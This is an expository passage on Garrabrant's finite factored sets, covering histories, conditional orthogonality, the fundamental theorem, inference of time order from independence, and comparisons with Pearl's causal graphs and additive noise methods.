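The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. For example, if the possible worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11 and the factors are the two bits, the history of each bit contains only that bit. The exclusive-or (XOR) of the bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Its history contains both factors, since neither bit alone determines it. A constant has an empty history.

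Garrabrant proves that a smallest set always exists by showing that if two sets of factors, C and D, each determine a variable X, then the factors they share also determine X. If two worlds s and t agree on the shared factors, we can build a world u that takes the factors in C from s and all other factors from t. X has the same value in u as in s, because u agrees with s on C. But u also agrees with t on D, because any factors in D that came from s are shared, and s and t agree on those. So X has the same value in u as in t, and therefore the same value in s and t, which proves that the shared factors determine X.

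Histories define two relations between variables. X and Y are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is no later than Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history, and strictly earlier if Y's history also contains at least one other factor. So the two bits are orthogonal, and each is strictly earlier than their XOR.

MIRI's slides for Garrabrant's talk illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. The factors are the initial states of the cells, which determine all later states. The history of a cell after one step is a square of nine initial cells, and after three steps it is a square of 49. A cell after one step is therefore strictly earlier than the cell two columns to its right after three steps, because the larger square contains the smaller one. Two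 cells after one step are orthogonal if they are at least three rows or three columns apart. The time order here matches what one would expect of physical time, although it is defined without reference to a clock.

Garrabrant also shows that orthogonality alone determines the time order. X is no later than Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If X's history contained a factor missing from Y's, that factor would be a variable orthogonal to Y but not to X.

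A function of a variable is never later than the variable, since any factors that determine the variable also determine the function. Garrabrant hopes to use this to remove loops from descriptions of agents. An agent chooses by forecasting what will happen, and what happens depends on its choice. If a single node stands for both the forecast and the outcome, the arrows form a loop, which a causal graph does not allow. If the forecast is instead a coarse version of the outcome, the histories of the forecast, choice and outcome could be {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, with no loop.

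Daniel Filan, who interviewed Garrabrant for AXRP, objected that forecasts can be wrong, so they are not really functions of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but thought that a high-level model could still treat them as functions of what happens. This answer is incomplete because a forecast with its own source of error may have a factor in its history that the outcome lacks, in which case the forecast is not earlier than the outcome.

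### What happens when the agent learns something

New information can make orthogonal variables depend on each other. If we learn that the two bits are equal, for example, either bit reveals the other. To deal with this, Garrabrant defines the conditional history of X given an event E as the smallest set H of factors with two properties:

- **Determination:** among the worlds in E, the factors in H determine X.
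- **Closure:** if s and t are any two worlds in E, then the world that takes the factors in H from s and the remaining factors from t is also in E.

According to MIRI's slides, conditional history would not be well defined without the closure condition. Let E = {00, 11} be the event that the bits are equal. Within E, either factor alone determines the first bit. The intersection of the two single-factor sets is empty, and the empty set does not determine the first bit, so determination alone gives no smallest set.

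The closure condition excludes both of these candidates, because taking the first factor from 00 and the second from 11 gives 01, which is not in E. Only the empty set and the set of both factors satisfy closure here, so each bit's conditional history contains both factors.

Not every event ties factors together in this way. If we instead learn that the first bit is 1, the remaining worlds are 10 and 11, and recombining them always gives one of those two worlds. The first bit is now constant, so its conditional history is empty, and the second bit's conditional history still contains only the second factor.

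X and Y are orthogonal given an event if their conditional histories have no factor in common. They are orthogonal given a variable Z if they are orthogonal given every value of Z. The two bits are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given their XOR, because once the XOR is fixed at either value, each bit determines the other. This is the pattern of a collider in a causal graph.

The copy example now causes no difficulty. One factor is the position of the switch, and the other, the noise, is whether the lamp fails to match it. Together they give four possible worlds. X and Y divide these worlds in the same way, so as partitions they are the same variable.

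| Variable | History | History once Y is known |
|---|---|---|
| X, the switch | position | empty |
| Y, the record | position | empty |
| W, the lamp | position and noise | noise |

The unconditional histories of X and W both contain the position, so X and W are not orthogonal. Their histories given Y are disjoint, so X and W are orthogonal given Y. The same holds with X and Y exchanged. One factored set therefore implies all the facts that no causal graph could represent together.

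The method also works for functions that lose information. Garrabrant proves that a variable X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when X is a function of Y, since knowing Y then fixes the value of X. Determinism is therefore a special case of conditional orthogonality in this framework.

### The fundamental theorem

So far, orthogonality concerns only how variables depend on factors, without any probabilities. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects it with statistics. It considers every probability distribution that makes the factors independent, so that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its parts. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for every such distribution P and all values x, y and z,

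P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z).

When P(z) is positive, this equation means that x and y are independent given z. When P(z) is zero, both sides are zero.

Orthogonality implies independence, and the proof is fairly easy. Suppose that X and Y are orthogonal given z, and let H be the conditional history of X. The closure condition lets us combine any values that the factors in H take within z with any values that the other factors take within z. Learning z therefore leaves these two groups of factors independent. Within z, X depends only on the factors in H and Y depends only on the others, so X and Y are independent given z.

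The hard direction is to show that if X and Y are independent given Z in every such distribution, then they are orthogonal given Z. Garrabrant's proof represents events by polynomials. For the two bits, let a₀ and a₁ be the weights of the values 0 and 1 for the first bit, and let b₀ and b₁ be those for the second. Each world is a product of weights, and each event is the sum of its worlds:

- The first bit is 1: a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ = a₁(b₀ + b₁).
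- The bits are equal: a₀b₀ + a₁b₁.

The first polynomial splits into a part for each factor, but the second cannot be split at all. In general, the polynomial for an event splits into one irreducible part for each block of factors that the event ties together. The proof then has four steps:

1. Move everything in the equation above to one side and replace each probability with the polynomial for its event. Any positive weights can be rescaled into a distribution that makes the factors independent, so the resulting polynomial is zero for all positive weights. A polynomial with this property is zero everywhere.
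2. It follows that the polynomial for z divides the product of the polynomials for "x and z" and "y and z", whatever x and y are.
3. Take one irreducible part of the polynomial for z. Polynomials factor uniquely, as whole numbers do into primes, so this part must divide the polynomial for "x and z" or the one for "y and z". If it failed to divide the first for some x and the second for some y, it could not divide their product. It therefore divides the first for every x or the second for every y.
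4. If it divides the polynomial for "x and z" for every x, the corresponding block of factors makes no difference to X once z is known, so no factor in the block belongs to X's conditional history. Otherwise, the same is true of Y. No factor can then belong to both histories.

Let z be the event that the two bits are equal, x the event that the first bit is 0, and y the event that the second bit is 0. Both "x and z" and "y and z" contain only the world 00, so the product of their polynomials is a₀²b₀². The polynomial of z, a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, does not divide this product, so the bits are not orthogonal given z.

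### One distribution and all distributions

The theorem refers to every distribution with independent factors, but a real data set comes from only one. If the second bit is 1 with probability exactly one half, the first bit is independent of the XOR, although their histories share a factor. This independence disappears if the probability changes to 0.51. The XOR is then 1 with probability 0.51 when the first bit is 0 and 0.49 when it is 1. (Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar point by giving the first bit a slight bias, but that alone would leave the independence intact.)

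Inferring orthogonality from data therefore requires assuming that there are no such coincidences. This assumption is much like faithfulness and is usually defended in the same way. It is easier to accept here, however, because a factored set does not treat determinism as a coincidence. In the copy example, the record matches the switch under every distribution on the factored set, so the independences do not depend on exact numerical values.

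Probabilities of exactly one half remain a problem. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said that neither his system nor Pearl's allows for rational probabilities that simply happen. A Bayesian with no reason to favor either of two possibilities will often give each a probability of one half, which can create independences that the structure does not explain.

### Rules for independence

A theory of causal structure must also specify which independences follow from others. In the table below, (Y, Z) is the variable that records both Y and Z, and ⊥ stands for independence, d-separation or orthogonality, depending on the column. Each rule also applies when another variable is known throughout.

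| Rule | Content | Independence | d-separation | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥ Y, then Y ⊥ X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition | If X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak union | If X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Z given Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction | If X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intersection | If X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | No | Yes | No |
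| Composition | If X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | No | Yes | Yes |

The first four rules are the semigraphoid axioms. Symmetry follows immediately from the definition of orthogonality. Decomposition holds because the history of (Y, Z) is the union of the histories of Y and Z, so a history disjoint from the union is disjoint from each part. Composition holds because a history disjoint from both parts is disjoint from their union. Weak union and contraction need a further lemma, which Garrabrant proves: if X and Y are orthogonal given an event, then also conditioning on the value of Y does not change X's history.

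The copy example shows why it is an advantage that orthogonality does not obey the intersection rule. The lamp is independent of the switch given the record, and of the record given the switch. Intersection would then make the lamp independent of the two together, but it depends on them. Statistical independence obeys the rule whenever every combination of values has positive probability. A copy, like any other function of a variable, violates this condition. For example, the switch is never on while the record shows it as off. Since d-separation always obeys the rule, no graph can represent such cases correctly.

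Orthogonality obeys the composition rule, which statistical independence can violate. Under this rule, a variable that is independent of each of two others is also independent of the two taken together. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted by XOR with a key of random bits. The message is independent of the key and of the encrypted text, which looks like random bits to anyone without the key, but the key and the encrypted text together reveal the message. Orthogonality requires that two variables share no factors. In a factored set with the message and the key as factors, the message and the encrypted text both depend on the message factor, so they are not orthogonal even though they are statistically independent.

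A cryptographer deliberately gives the key bits a probability of exactly one half, which makes the encrypted text independent of the message. One could call this independence a coincidence because it depends on that exact probability, but it is designed, and neither finite factored sets nor d-separation captures it.

The problem is worse for four equally likely worlds, numbered 0 to 3. Any two of the questions "Is it below 2?", "Is it even?" and "Is it 0 or 3?" are independent. If all three pairs were orthogonal, composition would make the first question orthogonal to the other two combined. But the other two determine its answer, so it would be orthogonal to itself, which is possible only for a constant. So no factored set can represent all three independences. Garrabrant calls this a major obstacle to applying the theory to logical induction, where he expects such distributions to appear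 often.

### What replaces the graph

Garrabrant developed his framework as a counterpart to Pearl's, and MIRI's slides match each notion in one with a notion in the other. The last column adds the main difference between each pair.

| Pearl | Garrabrant | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A given collection of variables | All partitions of a given set | Nobody has to choose the variables in advance |
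| Causal graph | Finite factored set | Factors are independent sources, not the variables of interest |
| Directed path from X to Y | X is strictly earlier than Y | The order also covers functions of variables |
| No common ancestor | Orthogonality | A copy shares all the factors of the original |
| d-separation | Conditional orthogonality | The intersection rule no longer holds |
| d-separation matches independence in all distributions that fit the graph | Fundamental theorem | The variables may be functions of one another |

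Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored set. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of its parents' values, which determines the variable's value when that combination occurs. In the chain switch → relay → lamp, the switch needs one factor. The relay needs two, one for its state when the switch is on and one for when the switch is off. The lamp also needs two. For the variables in the graph, conditional orthogonality then agrees exactly with d-separation, and "strictly earlier" agrees with "is an ancestor of". The classical theorem about d-separation follows as a special case of theirs.

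Part of this was already in Pearl's theory. His structural causal models make every variable a function of background variables, which are often assumed to be independent, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that factors play the same role. Garrabrant added definitions of history and conditional orthogonality for arbitrary functions of the factors, and proved that these definitions match statistical independence.

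Garrabrant's framework has no arrows and therefore no direct causes. Adding an arrow from the switch to the lamp in the chain above would not change the time order, in which the switch comes before the relay and the relay before the lamp. It would change only conditional orthogonality, since the switch and the lamp would no longer be orthogonal given the relay. Garrabrant sees an advantage in having only an ancestry relation. Whether a cause is direct depends on which intermediate variables someone has listed, and with all partitions available one can always look for a finer description. He hopes this will eventually allow the theory to describe continuous time.

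Factored sets still lose a distinction that causal graphs can express. Suppose one teacher adds up a student's marks on the first three questions of an exam, and another adds up the marks on all ten. If the marks are the factors, the first total is strictly earlier than the second, whether the second teacher started from the first total or added all ten marks afresh, and even if the second teacher finished first. A causal graph can distinguish these cases by including or omitting an arrow between the totals. A factored set can do so only with additional factors, such as whether the first teacher made a mistake in the addition.

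Finite factored sets also lose the readable picture that a graph provides. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said his approach was to "throw all the graphs away". One can draw a factored set as a box with one axis per factor, but the short chain above already needs five axes and has 32 possible worlds. A binary variable with ten binary parents needs 1,024 factors of its own. A program can check d-separation quickly, but checking conditional orthogonality directly from its definition means going through a set of worlds that grows exponentially with the number of factors.

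## Inferring time order from independence

The fundamental theorem lets one derive the independences in the data from a factored set. Inferring time order from data requires reasoning in the other direction. Pearl's method does this by using independences to rule out causal graphs, while Garrabrant's method uses them to rule out factored sets. Garrabrant's method can sometimes determine the order of two variables when causal graphs on those two variables cannot.

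### Outcomes, models and records

Pearl's method takes the division of the world into variables as given, and Garrabrant points out that this division can be wrong. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason carefully about variables that have little to do with the illness. Garrabrant starts with only a finite set Ω of outcomes that an observer can tell apart, and a probability distribution on it. He treats every partition of Ω as a variable, which gives 15 variables if the outcomes are the values of two bits and 4,140 if they are the values of three.

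The method factors a set of underlying worlds rather than Ω itself, because the observer may be unable to see some distinctions that matter. A model of Ω is a finite factored set together with a function f that assigns an outcome to each of its worlds. Several worlds can have the same outcome. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 when a switch is on and 0.2 when it is off. The switch and the lamp have four possible outcomes, but a natural model has six worlds. One factor is the position of the switch. The other is how the lamp responds, which is to be on regardless (probability 0.2), be off regardless (0.1), or copy the switch (0.7). The world where the switch is on and the lamp copies it has the same outcome as the world where the switch is on and the lamp is on regardless.

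The function f assigns every world in the model an outcome in Ω, and the outcome determines the value of each variable on Ω. Each of these variables is therefore also a variable on the worlds, so it has a history in the model.

Garrabrant uses an "orthogonality database" to record which independences hold in the data and which fail. It consists of two lists of triples (A, B, C) of variables. A and B must be orthogonal given C for every triple on the first list, and must not be for any triple on the second. If C is a constant, the orthogonality is unconditional. A model satisfies the database if its factored set agrees with both lists. We can infer that one variable is strictly earlier than another if this is true in every model that satisfies the database.

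If a database has one model, it has infinitely many, because one can always add factors that f ignores. The models can't be checked one by one, so inferring a time order requires a proof that covers all of them. Adding entries to the database can only eliminate models, so an order proved from a few entries still follows when the database grows.

### Two bits

Wache (2022), in *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, gives a numerical example with two bits, X and Y. Let Z be their exclusive-or.

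| X | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

X and Y are dependent, because X is 0 with probability 0.1 overall but only 1/82 when Y is 0. Causal graphs on X and Y allow three explanations: X influences Y, Y influences X, or a hidden variable influences both.

X and Z, however, are independent. Z is 0 with probability 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 when X is 0, and with probability 0.09/0.90 = 0.1 when X is 1. Assume that this independence reflects orthogonality, and take any model that satisfies the database:

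1. The histories of X and Z share no factor, because X and Z are orthogonal.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history belongs to the history of Y or of Z. By step 1, it cannot belong to Z's, so it belongs to Y's.
3. X and Y together determine Z, so by the same reasoning Y's history contains every factor in Z's history.
4. Z is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor belongs to Y's history but not to X's. X is therefore strictly earlier than Y.

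The proof uses only two entries in the database: X is orthogonal to Z, and Z is not orthogonal to itself. The simplest model, which has X and Z as its factors, also matches the rest of the data, since X and Z are the only independent pair among the 15 variables, apart from pairs that include the constant.

Garrabrant extends the argument to a third bit, W, which depends on Y as the lamp depends on the switch. X and W are then independent given Y, and three graphs on X, Y and W fit this, the two chains and the fork. Including Z, which is also independent of W given Y, implies that X is strictly earlier than Y and Y strictly earlier than W. Garrabrant's model for this case has 12 worlds for eight outcomes, and its factors are X, Z and a three-valued factor for W.

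He suggests that the order can also show which concepts are more basic. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, one could call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. If neither number nor color is evenly split, the argument implies that both come strictly before the distinction between grue and bleen. In this formal sense, number and color are primitive and the grue-bleen distinction is derived.

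Causal graphs give the same result for the two bits if Z is added as a variable. X and Z are independent, and each depends on Y, so if there are no hidden common causes, only the collider X → Y ← Z fits. Wache argues that hidden causes would not change this. If a hidden variable accounted for the dependence between Z and Y, it would have to determine Z completely, because X and Y together determine Z, and it could then replace Z in the graph. The new conclusion therefore comes from considering Z, which a researcher given only X and Y would have no particular reason to do.

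### Independence by coincidence

One reader of Wache's article wrote a short program that first sets Y to 1 with probability 0.18, then sets X to 1 with probability 1/2 if Y is 1 and 81/82 if Y is 0. The program produces exactly the probabilities in the table, even though Y influences X.

Wache replied that the program needs finely tuned numbers. X and Z are independent only if

P(00) · P(10) = P(01) · P(11),

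where the first digit is X and the second is Y. In the example, both sides are 0.0081. If the program used 0.98 instead of 81/82, Z would be 0 with probability 0.154 when X is 0 and 0.101 when X is 1. A program that chooses X and Z independently and then computes Y always satisfies the equation, whatever probabilities it uses. If the numbers in a program that starts with Y come from a continuous range, they satisfy it with probability zero.

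This argument, the usual defense of faithfulness, favors X as the earlier variable only if one already finds it plausible that something produces Y by flipping X with a fixed probability, whatever X is. A program can also choose X first and then choose Y with one probability when X is 0 and another when X is 1. Almost all such programs violate the equation too, because it requires Y to differ from X equally often for both values of X. A noisy communication line may flip X with a fixed probability, but many other mechanisms do not.

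A finite sample also can't show that the equation holds exactly. If the reader's program set X to 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 1/2 when Y is 1, Z would be 0 in 12.2 percent of cases where X is 0 and 11.8 percent where X is 1. A standard test at the 5 percent level would need almost 600,000 observations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With less data, the method would usually accept the independence and wrongly conclude that X is earlier.

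Another reader objected that the known theorems about faithfulness do not apply here. One covers linear models whose coefficients come from continuous distributions, whereas Z is constructed from X and Y. Constructed variables can easily violate faithfulness. For example, if Y and Z are both copies of X, then X and Y are independent given Z, which the fork Y ← X → Z does not imply. Wache answered that copies should count as a single variable, but agreed that the theorem's conditions do not hold in the two-bit example.

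Factored sets deal with the copies correctly, but the inference still needs the assumption that no independence is a coincidence. This assumption is broader than faithfulness for a graph because it covers every variable that one can define on the outcomes, so there are more opportunities for a coincidence.

### Two bits with no model

Now let the probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 be 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. X and Y are each 0 with probability one half, and they are dependent, since they are equal only 10 percent of the time. Z is 0 with probability 0.1 given either value of X, and likewise given either value of Y, so it is independent of each.

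No factored set reproduces exactly these independences. Since X and Z are independent, X is strictly earlier than Y by the proof above. But Y and Z are also independent, so the same proof with X and Y exchanged makes Y strictly earlier than X, which is a contradiction. The composition rule leads to a contradiction here, as it did for four equally likely worlds.

A factored set can still generate these probabilities. If X and Z are the factors and X is fair, Y gets the right probabilities, but it is independent of Z only by coincidence. The same is true with X and Y swapped. The data don't favor either explanation, and a database that records both independences rules out both explanations.

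Such data are easy to produce. A reader of Garrabrant's talk suggested letting X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. X and Y then each have probability one half, however height and age are related, which makes Z independent of X and of Y. Splitting any two related measurements at their medians therefore gives a database with no model.

The reader asked which real situations have the kind of typical probabilities the method needs. Garrabrant replied by describing the problem he wanted to solve. In a study of smoking, tar and cancer, someone could replace the tar and cancer variables with "how much bad stuff is in the body" and "the ratio of tar to cancer". Pearl's conclusions depend on which variables are used, and no observation can determine the right choice. This explains why one might want to consider every variable, but it doesn't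 answer the reader's question.

### Additive noise

MIRI's slides claim that Pearl's framework "blinds us from the natural next question" about two bits, namely whether X is independent of X XOR Y. Other researchers in causal inference had been testing such independences for years. They put two variables in order by assuming a form for the noise. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, assume that

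Y = f(X) + N,

where f is any function and the noise N is independent of X. If the data fit such a model from X to Y but not from Y to X, they infer that X causes Y. If the data fit in both directions or in neither, they draw no conclusion.

The two directions usually differ. Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, N is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. If Y is 0, X must be 0, but if Y is 1, X can be 0 or 1. The uncertainty about X therefore depends on Y, so no model of the form X = g(Y) + noise can have noise independent of Y.

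Peters and colleagues also allow addition that wraps around, as with days of the week. For variables with two values, this addition is exclusive-or. In the first two-bit example, Y is X plus Z, and Z is independent of X, so the data fit an additive noise model from X to Y. They do not fit one from Y to X, which would require X to be g(Y) plus noise independent of Y. If g leaves Y unchanged or flips it, the noise is Z or its opposite, and if g is constant, the noise is X or its opposite. In every case the noise depends on Y. The 2009 method therefore already gives Garrabrant's answer for this example, from the same independence.

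The next table compares the two methods on four distributions. The probabilities are for 00, 01, 10 and 11.

| Probabilities | Independent pairs among X, Y and Z | Factored sets | Additive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.81, 0.09 | X and Z | X strictly earlier than Y | X causes Y |
| 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | X and Z; Y and Z | No model | Undecided, fits both ways |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.09, 0.81 | X and Y | X and Y orthogonal, both strictly earlier than Z | Undecided, fits both ways |
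| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | None | No order between X and Y | Undecided, fits neither way |

The additive noise method handles the second distribution better, since "undecided" is the right answer when two explanations fit equally well. Peters and colleagues list this case as an exception because the model always works in both directions when X is uniform and f is a one-to-one linear function. For two bits, the model works in only one direction unless X or the noise is constant or exactly fair. For larger sets of values with wrap-around addition, they conjecture that similar exceptions are the only ones. They prove only that, outside these exceptions, a model that works in both directions must satisfy an extra condition, which typical probabilities do not meet.

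Factored sets are also more general because the proof for two bits requires only that any two of the three variables determine the third, not that they be related by addition. In an additive noise model, any two of f(X), N and Y determine the third, so the same four steps show that f(X) is strictly earlier than Y. If f is one-to-one, X is also strictly earlier than Y. If f loses information, X may have factors in its history that Y lacks, and the order between X and Y remains open. A researcher using factored sets therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how the noise combines with the cause, but has to search a much larger space of variables for an independence that might indicate it.

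Additive noise models also extend to many variables. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) proves that if continuous data come from such a model, the joint distribution generically determines the whole causal graph, whereas independences alone are often consistent with several graphs. Like Garrabrant's method, this one relies on an assumption about how the data are generated to reach its additional conclusions, but the assumption is explicit and a researcher can test whether it fits.

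### Algorithms and data

In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether his inference problem is decidable, meaning that some program could always determine whether a given order follows from a given database. A program can search through models of increasing size, and if it finds one in which the order fails, the order does not follow. But if the order does follow, the search never ends, because there is always a larger model to check. A limit on the size of the models to check, calculated from the number of outcomes, would let the search end, but Garrabrant did not have one.

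A program could also search for proofs like the one for two bits, which combine facts about which histories overlap and which contain others. Garrabrant did not know whether such a search can be efficient. The size of the database is another difficulty, because a complete one has an entry for every triple of variables, or 3,375 entries for four outcomes and about 71 billion for eight. Many entries are trivial, and a proof may need only a few, but the program still has to find them.

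Garrabrant also proposed an inference that does not use independences. A factored set with n binary factors has only n adjustable probabilities, while a distribution on more than n + 1 outcomes has more than n. The distributions that the model can produce therefore form a thin surface within the space of all distributions. In the two-bit example, this surface is the set of distributions that satisfy the equation above. With more hidden factors, the surface may not include any independence between variables, but data that lie on it could still be evidence for the model. Garrabrant also proposed leaving f undefined for some worlds to represent filtered data, such as responses to a survey that only some people answer. This allows more models, so fewer conclusions follow.

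He did not develop either proposal into an algorithm. His paper contains no test for finite samples, and the inference seems to have no published implementation and no trial on real data.

Additive noise models have had a statistical test and a practical search method since 2009. Peters and colleagues fit a function in each direction and use a chi-squared test to check whether the remaining noise is independent of the input. They cannot try every function, since 20 values of X and 16 of Y already allow 2⁸⁰. Their program starts with the most common value of Y for each value of X and then adjusts one value at a time. In one simulation with about ten billion possible functions, it checked about 100 on average and always found the right one. They also generated 1,000 random models on the integers, with 1,000 observations each. The program found the correct direction in 89.9 percent of cases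 and gave no answer in the rest, but these data came from models that satisfied its assumptions. *A Subsampling-Based Method for Causal Discovery on Discrete Data* (2021) cites several later methods for discrete data that use other criteria, including one that prefers the direction with the shorter description.

Peters and colleagues used real data to test whether an abalone's sex (male, female or infant) influences the shellfish's length, diameter and height. With 1,000 animals, the result was the expected direction for all three measurements. As they added more of the 4,177 animals, the test eventually rejected the correct direction too, because the noise was only approximately independent. With 1,000 observations of month and temperature from a German town, it rejected both directions, although the evidence against the correct one was much weaker. They suggest preferring the direction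 that the test rejects more slowly as data are added. Garrabrant's method has no such fallback, because an independence is either in the database or not, and the order of X and Y depends on a single entry.

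## Interventions, infinite spaces and factored space models

A causal graph can often be used to predict what happens when someone changes a variable. Factored sets give variables a time order, but that alone is not enough to make such predictions, and Garrabrant's 2021 theory has no counterpart to the tools Pearl built for reasoning about actions.

### Actions and counterfactuals

Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability that Y takes the value y if someone sets X to x from outside. This can differ from P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where X happens to be x. In the earlier example of a relay that drives two lamps, the second lamp is on with probability 0.82 if the first is on. But if someone turns the first lamp on by hand, the second is still on with probability 0.5. In the graph, setting a variable means deleting the arrows into it and fixing its value, while every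 other variable depends on its parents as before.

One can often use the graph to calculate the effect of an action without performing it. Suppose that half of all patients are severely ill, and that severity influences both who takes a drug and who recovers.

| Patients | Share who take the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
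| Mildly ill | 20 percent | 90 percent | 80 percent |

Overall, 58 percent of those who take the drug recover, against 70 percent of those who don't. The drug looks harmful because sicker patients take it more often. If severity (z) is the only common cause of taking the drug (x) and recovering (y), then

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z)P(z).

By this formula, 70 percent would recover if everyone took the drug and 55 percent if nobody did.

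Pearl generalized such calculations with the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". The rules let one add or drop an observation, exchange an action for an observation, or drop an action, provided that certain variables are d-separated in a suitably altered graph. In 2006 two teams independently proved that the rules are complete, meaning that if they cannot remove every "do" from an expression, no other method can calculate it from the graph and observational data alone.

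A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Calculating one requires a structural causal model, which replaces each variable's probabilities with an equation:

X = f(parents of X, noise).

The noise terms of different variables are independent. One first infers the noise from what actually happened, then changes the action and recalculates the outcome.

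Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with or without a treatment. In one model, noise alone determines who recovers. In another, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. No experiment on groups of patients can distinguish the two models. But in the first model, a treated patient who recovered would also have recovered without treatment, while in the second, that patient would not have.

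### What a factored set leaves open

The 2021 paper lists counterparts to ancestors and d-separation but lists none for the do-operator. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said he was comparing his theory with the early part of Pearl's work, which infers temporal structure from statistical data. In a footnote to the paper, he limits his criticism of Pearl to the claim that, without data from interventions, Pearl's framework lacks tools for inferring time order among variables that largely determine one another.

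He did suggest in the interview that one can view a factored set as a theory of intervention. Each world is a list with a value for each factor, so we can imagine changing a single value and keeping the rest. The paper's "chimera function" makes this precise by combining the values of some factors in one world with the values of the remaining factors in another.

Interventions are hard to define in a factored set because most variables are not factors. Suppose the factors are two bits and the actual world is 00. Setting the first bit to 1 gives 10. Setting the exclusive-or of the bits to 1 could give either 10 or 01, and the factored set does not determine which. Pearl avoids this ambiguity because each variable in a graph has its own mechanism, and an intervention replaces only that mechanism.

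Without interventions, "before" is also weaker than "causes". Suppose a relay drives two lamps. Lamp A copies the relay perfectly, while lamp B sometimes fails. The history of A contains only the relay's factor, and the history of B contains that factor and B's noise. A is therefore strictly before B, although unplugging A would have no effect on B.

Matthias Mayer, a co-author of the 2024 paper on factored space models, excludes such cases in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) by requiring every variable in a structural causal model to have its own noise. If Y's history contains all of X's history in such a model, then X is an ancestor of Y, because Y depends on X's own noise, which can reach Y only through X. Lamp A violates the condition because it has no noise.

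Mayer applies this to two numerical measurements, V₁ and V₂. He concludes that V₁ is an ancestor of V₂ if V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂ and the independence is not a coincidence. This is Garrabrant's argument about two bits, with addition instead of exclusive-or. Mayer states the example without the condition about noise, but his proof relies on it. Without it, V₁ could be an exact copy of a hidden variable H, and V₂ could be N − H, where N is independent noise. Then V₁ + V₂ = N, which is independent of V₁, yet V₁ has no influence on V₂.

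### Factored space models

In their 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues restate the theory in terms of probability. A finite factored set becomes a factored space, Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ, and its factors become background variables. A distribution factorizes over the space if these variables are independent under it.

Structural independence is a new name for conditional orthogonality, and "structural time" is the order that the 2021 paper called time. Garrabrant and colleagues explain structural time by imagining that the background variables become known one after another. If X is structurally before Y, then X is settled no later than Y, whatever order the background variables become known in.

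A factored space model has a weaker requirement than the models of 2021, which had to match a list of independences and dependences. It only needs some distribution that factorizes over the space and gives the outcomes their actual probabilities, which is always possible with a single factor. The stricter requirement is now the "perfect map", a model whose structural independences among a chosen family of variables are exactly the independences in the data. Two bits whose joint outcomes have probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 had no 2021 model that matched all their independences. They do have a factored space model, but there is still no perfect map for the two bits and their exclusive-or. The definition of a perfect map also starts from a chosen family of variables, which is what Garrabrant originally objected to in Pearl.

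The main theorem is the fundamental theorem of 2021 with a new proof by Mayer. It establishes that, for any three variables on a finite factored space, structural independence always implies statistical independence (soundness), and no other independence holds in every distribution that factorizes over the space (completeness).

The paper adds a stronger form of completeness, which requires the independence to hold only in all the factorizing distributions close to some particular one. This is enough because the condition for independence is a polynomial equation, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a neighborhood is zero everywhere. An independence that requires an exactly fair bit fails this test because it disappears in nearby distributions. Data collected under varying conditions could therefore help expose coincidences, although a finite number of conditions never covers a whole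 neighborhood.

The theorem covers only finite spaces and discrete variables. The paper describes causal graphs as highly successful at modeling interventions and counterfactuals, but defines neither for factored spaces.

### From a graph to a factored space

The chain switch → relay → lamp becomes a factored space with five factors, one for each variable and combination of its parents' values:

- s: the position of the switch
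- r₁ and r₀: the state of the relay if the switch is on, and if it is off
- l₁ and l₀: the state of the lamp if the relay is on, and if it is off

For example, if s is on and r₁ is off, the relay is off and the lamp's state is l₀. The values of r₀ and l₁ make no difference in that world.

We can now check in both ways whether the switch and the lamp are independent given the relay. In the graph, the only path between them is a chain through the relay. Conditioning on the relay blocks this path, so the switch and the lamp are d-separated.

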